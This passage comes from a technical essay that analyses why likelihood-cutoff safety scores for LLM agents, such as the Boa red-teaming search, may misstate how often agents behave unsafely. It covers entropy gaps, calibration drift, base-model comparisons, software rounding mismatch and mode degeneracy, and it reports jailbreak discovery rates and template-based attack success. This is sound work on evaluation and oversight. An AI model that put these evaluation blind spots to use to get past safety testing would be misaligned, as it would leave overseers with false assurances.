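n > ln(1/ε) / (H − H₂)

With an ε of one in 10,000, this is 9.21 divided by 0.127, or about 73 tokens. H₂ is smaller than H unless every permitted token is equally probable, so the gap grows as runs get longer.

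Each less likely token lowers a run's probability by a factor of nine, so the cutoff limits how many of them a run may contain. We can therefore calculate the exact share of runs in budget by counting these tokens.

| Tokens in the run | Less likely tokens in an average run | Most that the cutoff allows | Share of runs in budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 99% |
| 50 | 5 | 6 | 77% |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 32% |
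| 200 | 20 | 12 | 3.2% |
| 500 | 50 | 25 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 46 | 1 in 4 billion |

At 500 tokens, the safety score would describe only the most predictable 1 in 28,000 of the model's runs. The runs that contribute most to Lₙ are even less typical, with only about six less likely tokens, compared with 50 in a typical run. If the model's unsafe runs were as predictable as its safe ones, the score could still be correct by luck. Otherwise, it would be skewed toward whichever kind of behavior, safe or unsafe, the model carries out more predictably.

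A smaller ε can't fix this for all lengths at once. To include the average 1,000-token run, ε would have to be about 10⁻⁵⁵, which would also include every possible 20-token output. The cutoff depends on length to avoid this problem, but as length grows, Lₙ shrinks more slowly than the probability of an ordinary run.

An evaluator has to estimate Lₙ from samples, which makes the cutoff looser. The runs that contribute most to Lₙ are so rare that a reliable estimate at 500 tokens would take around 10¹⁴ samples. With 1,000 samples, the most predictable run would typically contain about 30 less likely tokens, and the estimate of Lₙ would be roughly 100 billion times too low. About 3 percent of runs would then be in budget instead of one in 28,000. More samples would raise the estimate and make the cutoff stricter, so two evaluators using the same ε but different sample sizes could count very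 different sets of trajectories as in budget.

### How real models differ from the two-token example

Real models don't keep the same probabilities at every step. The gap between the two entropies is small where the model is nearly certain, and it disappears when the permitted tokens are equally likely. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the average run would stay in budget for about 256 tokens instead of 73. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) uses the example of a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. A typical sequence of n tosses has a probability of about 0.54ⁿ, while Lₙ is 0.58ⁿ, so the average sequence falls out of budget after about 139 tosses.

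The calculation applies to the probabilities that remain after the decoder truncates the distribution. Top-p sampling with p set to 0.9, for example, would remove the less likely token from the two-token model, making every run the same. In the oracle study, truncation still left Llama 3.1 8B with more than two candidate tokens per step on average.

Yang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty usually falls as it writes, which would slow the growth of the gap in long outputs. They also found that inserting unexpected text could raise the uncertainty again. Every tool result adds text the model didn't write, so an agent's uncertainty may rise repeatedly during a run. Nobody appears to have measured H and H₂ along agent trajectories, so the length at which most trajectories would fall outside the budget is unknown.

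Differences between runs can make the problem much worse than in the two-token model. Suppose one run in 1,000 gets stuck in a loop and repeats the same command word for word. The chance that two runs both do this is one in a million, so Lₙ is at least 10⁻⁶ for as long as the loop lasts. With an ε of one in 10,000, the cutoff is then at least 10⁻¹⁰. An ordinary 500-token run of the two-token model has a probability of about 10⁻⁷¹, so the loop alone would put practically everything else the agent does at that length below the cutoff.

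### What an ε of one in 10,000 means

A response exactly at the cutoff has probability ε × Lₙ. Lin and colleagues' reading, one jailbreak in 10,000 generations, is therefore correct only if Lₙ equals 1, meaning that the model always produces the same output. With the stock refusal, a response at the cutoff would appear once in 40,000 generations. In the two-token model, it would appear about once in a million generations at 23 tokens, the average length of a refusal by Llama 3.1 8B, and about once in 10²¹ at 200 tokens.

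These are the frequencies of single responses. The behavior as a whole may be far more common. For example, 10 percent of model A's output is harmful, but no single harmful response is above the cutoff. ε therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how often an unsafe behavior occurs.

Lin and colleagues also tested how ε affects the results on Llama 3.1 8B, with the default decoder and 128 harmful requests:

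| ε | Prompts with an unsafe response found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31 | 24.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 40 | 31.25% |

An ε of 1 admits any response at least as probable as the baseline, which can be a very small number. If ε were a frequency, a value of 1 would correspond to jailbreaks that appear in every generation. The test shows that the discovery rate depends on the cutoff, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives an unsafe response to any of these prompts. The figures are also minimums, because the search had only ten minutes per prompt and a lower cutoff gives it more branches to explore.

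Lin and colleagues conclude that many jailbreaks are so improbable that ordinary sampling would need a prohibitive number of attempts to find them. That is true of each individual response, but an evaluator only needs to find one harmful response, whichever it is. Seeing a particular harmful response from model A might take 10 million samples, while seeing any harmful response would take about ten. Their direct comparison is better evidence, because Boa found unsafe responses to about twice as many prompts as plain sampling did. For some of the prompts where only Boa found an unsafe response, such responses were probably rare.

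The repeated-sampling experiment by Angell and colleagues provides a rough comparison. Llama 3.1 8B answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once, about three times the share that Boa found with an ε of one in 10,000. But Angell and colleagues used different requests and a different judge, and they sampled at a temperature of 1 without the truncation used in Boa's tests, so the difference can't be attributed to the cutoff alone. It is still a reason not to treat the two figures as interchangeable.

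Changing the decoder had a larger effect than changing ε. When Lin and colleagues switched Llama 3.1 8B to top-k sampling, Boa found unsafe responses to more than 90 percent of prompts whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Top-k sampling keeps unlikely tokens that top-p sampling removes, which makes more unsafe responses possible. Lin and colleagues explain that top-k sampling reveals which alternatives exist even if they carry little probability. The frequency of unsafe responses may therefore have risen much less than the discovery rate.

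In the oracle study, they estimated Lₙ from harmless prompts, which makes ε even harder to interpret but may have improved the results. Suppose an evaluator did the same for model A, whose responses are 50 tokens long, and the answers to harmless prompts behaved like the two-token model. Lₙ would be about 0.00005 instead of 0.25, and the cutoff would be about five in a billion. All of model A's responses would be in budget, and its score would be the correct 0.9. The length problem would remain, because varied answers also have a gap between H and H₂.

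### Three versions of the safety score

Lin and colleagues define the score as a share of probability, but they appear to have reported the fraction of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe. We therefore can't tell from the published agent scores whether the defined score tracks frequency.

The reported score could differ greatly from the defined score. Suppose that every trajectory is in budget and that unsafe ones have a combined probability of 1 percent. The defined score is then 0.99. If Boa's search, which is designed to find unsafe trajectories, explores 20 trajectories and 10 are unsafe, the reported score is 0.5. Another search method could find a different mix and give the same agent a different score.

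The description of the algorithm contains a third version, in which Boa weights the scores of its branches by probability. It scores unfinished branches using random completions, which can include trajectories that would fall below the cutoff. The result is therefore closer to a frequency estimate than the definition is.

The algorithm also applies ε differently between turns. It samples a set of trajectories, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and continues only from those whose rescaled probability is at least ε. This compares sampled trajectories with one another instead of with Lₙ, so a long turn can't be excluded just because a few very predictable trajectories dominate the baseline. But whether a trajectory is kept now depends on which others were sampled.

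A developer could reasonably use any of the three versions to find weak points or to compare two defenses under identical search settings. Only a probability-weighted score with known coverage would support a claim about how often an agent behaves unsafely.

### What the search still establishes

The best reply to these objections is that a search can be useful without representing the agent's ordinary behavior. The agent can still produce any unsafe trajectory that Boa finds, whatever its wording or length, and the combined probability of all such trajectories is still a lower bound on how often the agent behaves unsafely.

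Such a bound can be quite close. Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search that keeps the 20 most probable partial texts at each step, then added up the probabilities of all the near-copies it found. For one passage that Llama 2 7B reproduced about once in 100 attempts, the sum was 89 percent of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples. The search took about as much computation as generating 20 samples, which would probably have contained no copies.

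The method works well there because the probability is concentrated. For a 50-token text to have a probability of at least one in 1,000, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be at least 0.87. Cooper and colleagues show that such a text can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times, so a search that stays near the top choices is likely to find it. A 1,000-token trajectory would need a mean of 0.993 to have the same probability. Most unsafe agent runs are unlikely to be that predictable, and their frequency will come from very many individually improbable trajectories.

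When that happens, the lower bound is still valid but not very informative. For model A, the sum over in-budget harmful responses is zero, while the true frequency is 10 percent. For the two-token model at 500 tokens, the bound could never exceed one in 28,000, even if every run were unsafe. Neither result would mislead an evaluator who saw it labeled as a lower bound. The safety score, however, is divided by the probability in budget, so an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether it is based on half of an agent's behavior or nearly all of it.

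### Reporting coverage and checking against samples

A search that discards unlikely tokens can report the probability it discards instead of rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) does this, building on a method from *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) that checks a restricted tree of likely continuations. At each step, Kapoor and colleagues keep the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to α, up to a maximum of k tokens. They leave the original probabilities unchanged and assign the discarded probability to an "unknown" category.

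For model A, this kind of accounting would give 50 percent safe, zero harmful and 50 percent unknown. The frequency of harm could then be anywhere from zero to 50 percent. This range includes the true value and shows how much the search left unresolved.

If the retained tokens hold at least a share α of the probability at every step, the tree covers at least αᴸ of the total probability after L tokens. Kapoor and colleagues set α to 0.99 and L to 8, which would guarantee 92 percent coverage, but at 500 tokens the same α would guarantee only 0.7 percent. They also kept at most two tokens per step, so the guarantee fails wherever two tokens hold less than 99 percent of the probability.

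They then checked their scores against ordinary samples. They combined 30 harmful requests with 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 responses to each of the 540 prompts, and had a separate judge label the responses. The table shows how closely the ranking of prompts by score agreed with the ranking by sampled responses, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. It also shows how much more often attacks succeeded when the researchers used the highest-scoring template for each request instead of a random one.

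| Model | Rank correlation | Increase in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.72 | 4.9 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 7.4 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 2.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 6.7 times |

These correlations show that a partial tree can help evaluators decide which prompts to examine first. The scores still may not equal frequencies, since a method that reported a tenth of the true rate for every prompt would rank the prompts perfectly. The tree also covered only the first eight tokens of each response, so its judge mostly assessed whether the model had started to comply. In a separate search for new attack prompts, choosing the final prompt by this score instead of by an outcome judge lowered the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 58 to 24 percent.

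The same kind of check would be practical for Lin and colleagues' agent tests. Their average scores were around 0.5 or lower, so if those scores are close to the true rates, unsafe behavior is common enough to measure by plain sampling. Running each agent 300 times per prompt would estimate its unsafe rate with a standard error of at most three percentage points. For most of the models, that would take roughly 15 to 30 times as many tokens as Boa used. The researchers could compare the sampled rates with the defined score and the reported score at several values of ε, and report the total probability in budget for each prompt. A close match even on prompts that lead to long trajectories would suggest that scattered wording and length matter less in real agents than in the invented ones. If the scores diverged from the sampled rates as the probability in budget fell, the cutoff would be the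 likely cause.

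## Whether probabilities stay accurate over long sequences

A 5,000-token trajectory can easily have a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is too small to check by counting how often the trajectory recurs. Whether the probability is accurate depends on whose behavior an evaluator uses it to predict. The deployed agent's own probabilities, computed for the same context and decoder, are accurate for that agent at any length because its behavior is generated from them. But a model used to predict a human administrator, another agent or the agent's next version can assign inaccurate probabilities.

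Small errors in a stand-in grow quickly with sequence length because log-likelihoods add up over tokens. If its log-probabilities were too low by an average of 0.01 nats per token, too little to notice in a single token, it would underestimate the probability of a 100-token sequence by a factor of 2.7, a 1,000-token sequence by 22,000, and a 5,000-token sequence by about 5 × 10²¹.

### How small errors accumulate

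During pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it has to continue its own output. If it produces an odd token, the text becomes less like its training data, and its next prediction is likely to be worse.

Ordinary tests can miss this. For example, a model could match human writers perfectly, except for a one-in-1,000 chance at each token of lapsing into nonsense and never recovering. Its error on human text would be only about 0.001 nats per token.

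| Tokens | Factor by which the model underestimates human text | Share of the model's own texts that contain nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 149 | 99% |

A test of entropy calibration can reveal the problem. In this example, the log loss on human text is the same at every position, but the entropy per token of the model's own texts rises as more of them turn into nonsense.

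*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that models of the time were less certain about the next word in their own long generations than in human text. GPT-2's effective number of choices for the next word was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations. For three other models, the number was 23 to 66 percent higher on their own generations.

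They also proved how little accuracy on single predictions guarantees. If a model's average error is at most ε nats per token, the gap between its log loss and the entropy per token of its generations is at most

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε)/T)

where T is the length and M is the size of the vocabulary. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the likelihood cutoff, and the proof first mixes a little uniform randomness into the model.) Entropy per token can never exceed ln M, so the bound says nothing once the square root reaches 1. With an error of 0.01 nats per token, that happens after about 50 tokens. This is a worst case, and real models drift much less.

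### Drift in larger models

Cao and colleagues tested 19 models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem and had it write up to 1,024 more. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text was higher and kept rising.

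Larger models did only slightly better on prose. Calibration error fell roughly as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for the two prose datasets and −0.3 for code. A model ten times as large would have about 11 percent less error on prose and 50 percent less on code. The newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, improved faster, with exponents of about −0.13 and −0.35, or reductions of 26 and 55 percent for the same increase in size.

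Cao and colleagues attribute the difference between prose and code to how often rare items occur. In their simplified theory, a model goes off course when it produces something that appeared only once in its training data. If the frequency of the item ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing such an item scales as m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33. These predictions are fairly close to the measurements, but three datasets are too few to confirm the theory. If it is right, an agent's commands may drift less than the reasoning it writes between them.

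The rising entropy seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that a model's uncertainty usually falls as it writes. Differences in models and decoding settings may explain part of the discrepancy. Cao and colleagues got their main results by sampling at a temperature of 1 from base models, which have had no instruction tuning. Both instruction tuning and lower temperatures reduce entropy.

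### The effect of instruction tuning

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, lowers the entropy of a model's generations but raises its log loss on human text. In the largest models, the entropy was below the log loss after tuning. The size of the effect varied between model families, so this may not hold for every large model.

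Whether a model's entropy is above or below its log loss on human text matters to an evaluator who compares human behavior with the model's typical trajectories. Human text is more probable per token than the model's own samples when entropy is higher, as in the base models, and less probable when entropy is lower. Suppose a tuned agent's log loss averages 0.4 nats per token on its own terminal sessions and 1.0 on those of human administrators. A 500-token human session would then have a log probability 300 nats lower than the agent's typical session of that length. A cutoff based on the agent's own runs would exclude the human session, even though a person actually carried it out.

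Entropy calibration is also a weak test because it checks only an average, so a model can pass it even if its estimates for particular behaviors are wrong. For example, a model could overestimate how often administrators delete backups, underestimate how often they compress logs, and still have exactly the right entropy.

Researchers have tried to correct the entropy without making the model worse at predicting human text. Braverman and colleagues raise the probability of every complete sequence to a fixed power and rescale the results, but this is impractical because it requires summing over all possible sequences. Cao and colleagues prove that adjusting one token at a time can also work, given accurate predictions of how much entropy will follow each candidate token. They consider their procedure impractical too, because it needs a separate predictor for every token at every step.

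*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* develops a version that needs less computation because it looks only a limited number of tokens ahead and evaluates only the candidates that could still be chosen. In its tests on creative writing, summarization and mathematics, the entropy of the output was close to that of the target data. A correction like this might make a model a better stand-in for people, but applying it to a deployed agent would replace the agent's decoder and change how the agent behaves.

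### Rare but valid sequences

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so checking a model's sequence probabilities directly requires an artificial language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the true probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

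The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. They overestimated the probability of ill-formed sentences made by altering valid ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. One model learned the probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly after about five passes through the data but still underestimated those of new sentences.

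Any imperfect model must underestimate the log-probability of sentences drawn from the true language, on average. The average of the model's log-probability minus the true log-probability is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only for a perfect model. Two other results are more informative: the error was larger for rarer sentences, and some of the missing probability went to malformed text.

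This pattern is a problem for safety estimates. An evaluator might use a model to estimate how likely a human administrator is to delete the only backup, which is rare but possible. If the pattern carries over, the model's estimate will be too low, while its probabilities for garbled commands will be too high. However, the study used small models and sequences of at most 128 tokens. Today's models learn from far more text, so their errors on short sequences are probably much smaller.

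### A base model as the yardstick for a trained agent

An evaluator might also judge a trained agent using its base model, meaning the same model before that training, on the theory that the base model represents ordinary behavior. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, provide evidence on how well this would work. They trained Qwen3 models to complete tasks over many turns, with a small penalty for moving away from the base model, and compared each trained model with its base model.

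The base model first scored individual actions from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The average negative log-likelihood was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The two distributions overlapped substantially, so a typical action by the trained model had a score that was fairly ordinary for the base model's own actions.

The paper describes these figures as per-token averages, but its formula sums the negative log-likelihoods of all the tokens in an action. The figures are more likely sums. Qwen3 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would average 11.9 nats per token, and the base model would surely predict its own output better than that. If the figures are sums, the trained model's actions were about seven times less probable under the base model than the base model's own actions,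 by geometric mean.

Zhu and colleagues then compared the two models' probabilities for whole trajectories. By the end of the trained model's successful runs, its log-likelihood was about 228 nats higher than the base model's, so it was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely to produce those exact trajectories. For the base model's successful runs, the trained model's log-likelihood was only 26 nats higher.

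An advantage of 228 nats can build up without any very strange steps. Spread over 50 turns, the limit in these tests, it would be about 4.6 nats per turn, or a factor of 96 in probability. But the trajectory figure also includes the agent's written reasoning, which the action figure leaves out, so some of the gap could come from changes in that reasoning that have little effect on which commands the agent runs.

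The figure of 26 nats seems too large for the base model's successful runs to have been random samples from the probabilities used to score them. If they were, the trained model's average advantage on those runs could not exceed the logarithm of the ratio of its success rate to the base model's. Even if the trained model succeeded 100 times as often, that limit would be 4.6 nats. The decoder settings are a likely explanation, because Zhu and colleagues ran their evaluations at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p of 0.9, but their formulas adjust for neither. The same mismatch probably affects the figure of 228 nats.

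It is unlikely to account for most of the total, though, since subtracting the 26 nats leaves 202. Zhu and colleagues also compared pairs of trajectories of similar length from the same tasks. The trained model's advantage was 186 nats greater on its own trajectories than on the base model's. On BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, the difference was 806 nats.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gap may help explain why the trained model solves tasks that the base model rarely solves. The likelihoods alone don't establish this, because a long trajectory is improbable under any model that has several ways to proceed. A difference of 806 nats is a factor of about 10³⁵⁰, but the share of tasks solved changed far less. With eight attempts per task on BFCL, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 26.4 percent of tasks before training and 30.2 percent after. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 37.8 to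 45.0 percent.

A base model's probabilities are therefore a poor measure of how plausible a run is for the trained agent. Suppose an evaluator required a run to be at least one ten-thousandth as probable as the base model's typical run, a maximum shortfall of 9.2 nats. With a shortfall of 1.95 nats per action, the trained agent's average run would fall below the cutoff after five actions, even without counting its reasoning. The cutoff would exclude successful runs as well as harmful ones because training had changed the model.

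Reweighting samples from the base model wouldn't give a reliable estimate of what the trained agent will do, because the importance weights would vary far too much. An evaluator should instead use the trained agent's own probabilities or sample its behavior directly.

### When different software samples and scores

The same model can give different probabilities for the same text when it runs on different software. Developers usually generate text with an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM, but often calculate probabilities for training with separate software. An evaluator who samples an agent with one program and calculates probabilities with another is in effect scoring the agent with a slightly different model.

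The differences begin with rounding. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. A computer that adds 0.003 to 1 twice, rounding after each addition, gets 1, but if it adds the two small numbers together first, it gets 1.0078. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists several reasons why programs round differently, including the order in which they add numbers, the precision of each step and the low-level code they use. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) represents the combined effect as a small change to every logit. If no logit changes by more than 0.01, no token's log-probability changes by more than 0.02.

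The effect on a single token is usually tiny but occasionally large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities from an inference engine and from training software on a sentence written by Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding. Most were nearly identical, but at one position the most probable token was "that" in the inference engine and a colon with a line break in the training software, where it had a probability of 56 percent. In a training run with a smaller model, the average difference was small, but the largest in a batch could be close to 1 nat, which is a factor of 2.7 in probability.

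The paper also notes that a server's batch size can change the order of its calculations. An agent's probabilities may therefore depend slightly on how many other requests arrive at the same time.

Over a long run, these differences accumulate in two ways. Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the length. There is also a steady bias, because a sample comes from one distribution and a different one scores it, which is also why LeBrun and colleagues' models had to underestimate on average. The table shows both effects for hypothetical software whose log-probabilities differ independently at each token, with a standard deviation of 0.02 nats.

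| Tokens | Standard deviation of the total error (nats) | Average underestimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 20 |

At 100,000 tokens, the scoring software would make an average run look about 500 million times less probable than it was.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the problem grows with length. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model answer competition mathematics questions, then scored the answers using the same weights in different software. With BF16, the gap between the two log-likelihoods widened as answers got longer. With FP16, which also uses 16 bits but is eight times as precise, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller. At that ratio, a difference of 12 nats, or a factor of about 160,000 in probability, would shrink to half a nat,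 or a factor of 1.6.

The number format made little difference to the model's accuracy. On questions from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model scored 29.9 percent with BF16, 30.9 percent with FP16 and 28.4 percent with a 32-bit format. The frequency of a broad behavior, such as answering correctly, can therefore be fairly stable even when the probability of each exact answer is not. A rare behavior that depends on one close decision could be more sensitive.

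Besides rounding, mismatch can come from mistakes in what the sampling software reports, as Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) describe in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. The software may draw tokens with top-p sampling but report probabilities from another stage of the calculation. In the earlier example of a file command, top-p sampling raised the probability of "read" from 0.60 to 0.632. If every step were like that one, using the wrong set of probabilities would add an error of about 51 nats over 1,000 tokens.

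Retokenization is another source of error. The model may generate a word as two tokens, while the scoring software works from the finished text and splits the word differently. The software then calculates the probability of a token sequence the model never generated. Li and colleagues recommend passing on the original tokens and reporting the distribution they were sampled from. They also found that the numerical mismatch stays roughly constant during training, while the mismatch from using an outdated copy of the model grows as the current model changes.

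The zero-mismatch paper describes VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training software's to the last bit because it uses the same model code and a fixed order of calculation. Fixing the order makes the engine somewhat slower.

An evaluator who can't match the software could reweight to correct for the mismatch. But *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one token's ratio corrects only that token's distribution, not that of the text before it. Correcting a whole trajectory requires the full importance weight, which is often unreliable over long runs.

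The simplest solution is to save each token's probability when the deployed system draws it. Plain sampling avoids the issue completely.

### What would settle the question for agents

Cao and colleagues' samples stopped at 1,024 tokens and involved no tools, so they don't show how far an agent drifts over an hour of work. Tool results could reduce drift by regularly adding sound text that the agent didn't write. They could also increase it, since a mistaken command may lead to an error message or a broken file system unlike anything in the training data. To find out, researchers could record people and agents doing the same tasks in the same environment, then compare the model's log loss on the human sessions with the entropy of its own sessions, turn by turn.

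Even if the entropies matched, the model could still predict particular behaviors incorrectly. Researchers could test this more directly with behaviors common enough to count, such as checking for a backup before deleting a directory. They could sample the model to estimate how often people do this, then compare the estimate with the recorded sessions. With 1,000 human sessions, the standard error for a behavior that occurs in 5 percent of them would be about 0.7 percentage points. If the estimates were accurate for short tasks but not for long ones, accumulated error would be a likely cause.

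For trained agents, researchers could repeat Zhu and colleagues' comparison with the deployed decoder and report reasoning and actions separately. They could also start both models from the same points in a task and count how often each takes an action with a given effect, however it is worded. Similar frequencies despite a gap of hundreds of nats would mean that most of the gap comes from wording, while very different frequencies would mean that the training changed what the agent does.

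The software mismatch is the easiest to measure. An evaluator could save the probabilities from the deployed system for runs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, then score the same tokens with the software used for the safety estimate. A cutoff with an ε of one in 10,000 leaves a margin of 9.2 nats. If the two total log probabilities for a run differed by a large part of that margin, whether a trajectory met the cutoff could depend on rounding alone.

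## Whether the most likely behavior is realistic

A likelihood cutoff is meant to exclude far-fetched trajectories, which works only if likely behavior tends to be realistic. One test is to look at the mode, the most probable sequence under a model. Researchers have found that the mode is often empty, repetitive or generic, a problem called mode degeneracy.

### Empty translations and endless loops

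Translation systems have long used beam search, which looks for the most probable translation but can miss it. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a search that always finds it. The search starts with the beam search translation and explores alternatives. It abandons a partial translation once it becomes less probable than the best complete one so far. Every extra token lowers a translation's probability, so this never rules out the most probable translation.

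They applied the exact search to 2,169 English sentences and a system that translated into German. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 percent of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. Beam search, an approximate method, missed the most probable translation 57.7 percent of the time, and its translations were much better as a result. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the exact search scored 2.1.

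Open-ended writing has a different problem, which is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used GPT-2 Large to continue web pages, generating 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each decoder. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
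|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 candidates) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 22.73 | 0.22% |

GPT-2 gave human text a geometric mean probability of about 0.08 per token, compared with about 0.67 for text it generated by greedy decoding. In a loop, each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable.

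Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that a bad most likely output is weak evidence about the model as a whole. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from systems that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On text similar to the training data, an empty translation appeared at least once for 7.2 to 29.1 percent of sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it appeared only about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples. The samples were generally closer to human translations in length and word choice than beam search output was, although the average sample was a worse translation.

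A system can therefore translate almost every time someone samples from it and still have silence as its most probable output.

### Faulty models or noisy data

Stahlberg and Byrne blame an inherent bias in the models toward short outputs. With a larger and more accurate system, the most likely output was empty for only 25.8 percent of the sentences, which fits this explanation. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that language itself is partly the cause. People avoid stating the obvious, so a text in which every word is predictable is unlike anything a person would write.

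*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfect model's most likely output can be degenerate if the training data contains a little noise. Suppose the good answers to a prompt are all 100 tokens long and equally probable, at 1 nat per token. Each one has a probability of *e*⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Suppose also that, by mistake, one training example in a million has an empty answer. A model that fits this data perfectly gives the empty answer a probability of one in a million, making it about 10³⁷ times as likely as any good answer. Yet someone who drew a million samples would see it only about once.

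The noise becomes the most likely output because it is always the same, while good answers split their probability among an enormous number of wordings. If good answers average 1 nat per token, a one-in-a-million empty answer becomes the mode once they are longer than about 14 tokens. This would explain why the mode is more often empty for longer sentences. Yoshida and colleagues found that the probability of an empty translation fell as sentences got longer, but much more slowly than the probability of each good translation.

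Noise that varies has the opposite effect. A model trained on 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled would produce samples with ten errors on average. Only about one sample in 38,000 would have no errors, but the model's mode would be a story with perfect spelling. Whether the mode is more or less realistic than a sample therefore depends on the kind of noise in the data.

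Both explanations could be true of the same model. To tell them apart, researchers could compare how often a degenerate output appears in the model's samples with how often it appears in the training data. If it is much more common in the samples, that would suggest model error.

Yoshida and colleagues also found the exact modes of larger models for 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7 percent of the instructions with LLaMA-7B, a base model, compared with 16 percent for Alpaca and 7.7 percent for Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions. Some of the other modes only repeated all or part of the prompt. LLaMA-7B's nonempty modes were usually for factual questions with a single answer. Open-ended requests, which are closer to most agent tasks, tended to have empty modes.

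Fixing the output length in advance removed much of the problem in two smaller models, one for translation and one for stories. The researchers searched for the most probable output of exactly 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 tokens. Once the length allowed a complete sentence, the result was nearly always fluent and relevant. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable 12-token translation was accurate and only about five times less probable than the empty translation, with log-likelihoods of −9.60 and −7.91.

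Exact searches at greater lengths required too much computation, and Yoshida and colleagues did not run the fixed-length search on LLaMA-7B. Instead, they guided a beam search with a classifier that predicted whether a response would be good. Human raters preferred its responses to those of ordinary beam search 55 percent of the time, and preferred the ordinary beam search responses 30.5 percent of the time. Good responses with fairly high likelihoods therefore exist, but the researchers needed a classifier to find them.

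### Likelihood and human ratings

The most likely sequences are extreme cases, so they don't show how realism varies with likelihood in general. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, tested this relationship by asking 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations that a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 wrote for passages of web text. The continuations varied widely in likelihood, but all were 30 tokens long, so length could not affect the comparison.

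Average ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 nats and then fell. The researchers call this the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while one that soon began repeating the prompt had −14. For another prompt, the log-likelihoods were −229 for nonsense, −86 for a reasonable continuation and −23 for a repetitive one.

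Fewer than 0.5 percent of the model's samples were above the likelihood at which quality began to fall. Below that point, more probable text was usually better. The decline mainly affects methods that seek out high likelihoods, such as beam search.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) propose in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that people expect text to carry a certain amount of information, and that the best texts therefore have a negative log-likelihood close to the model's entropy. They had five people rate each of a set of stories and news summaries produced with several decoders. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside that range. The worst-rated texts tended to be far more probable than those within it.

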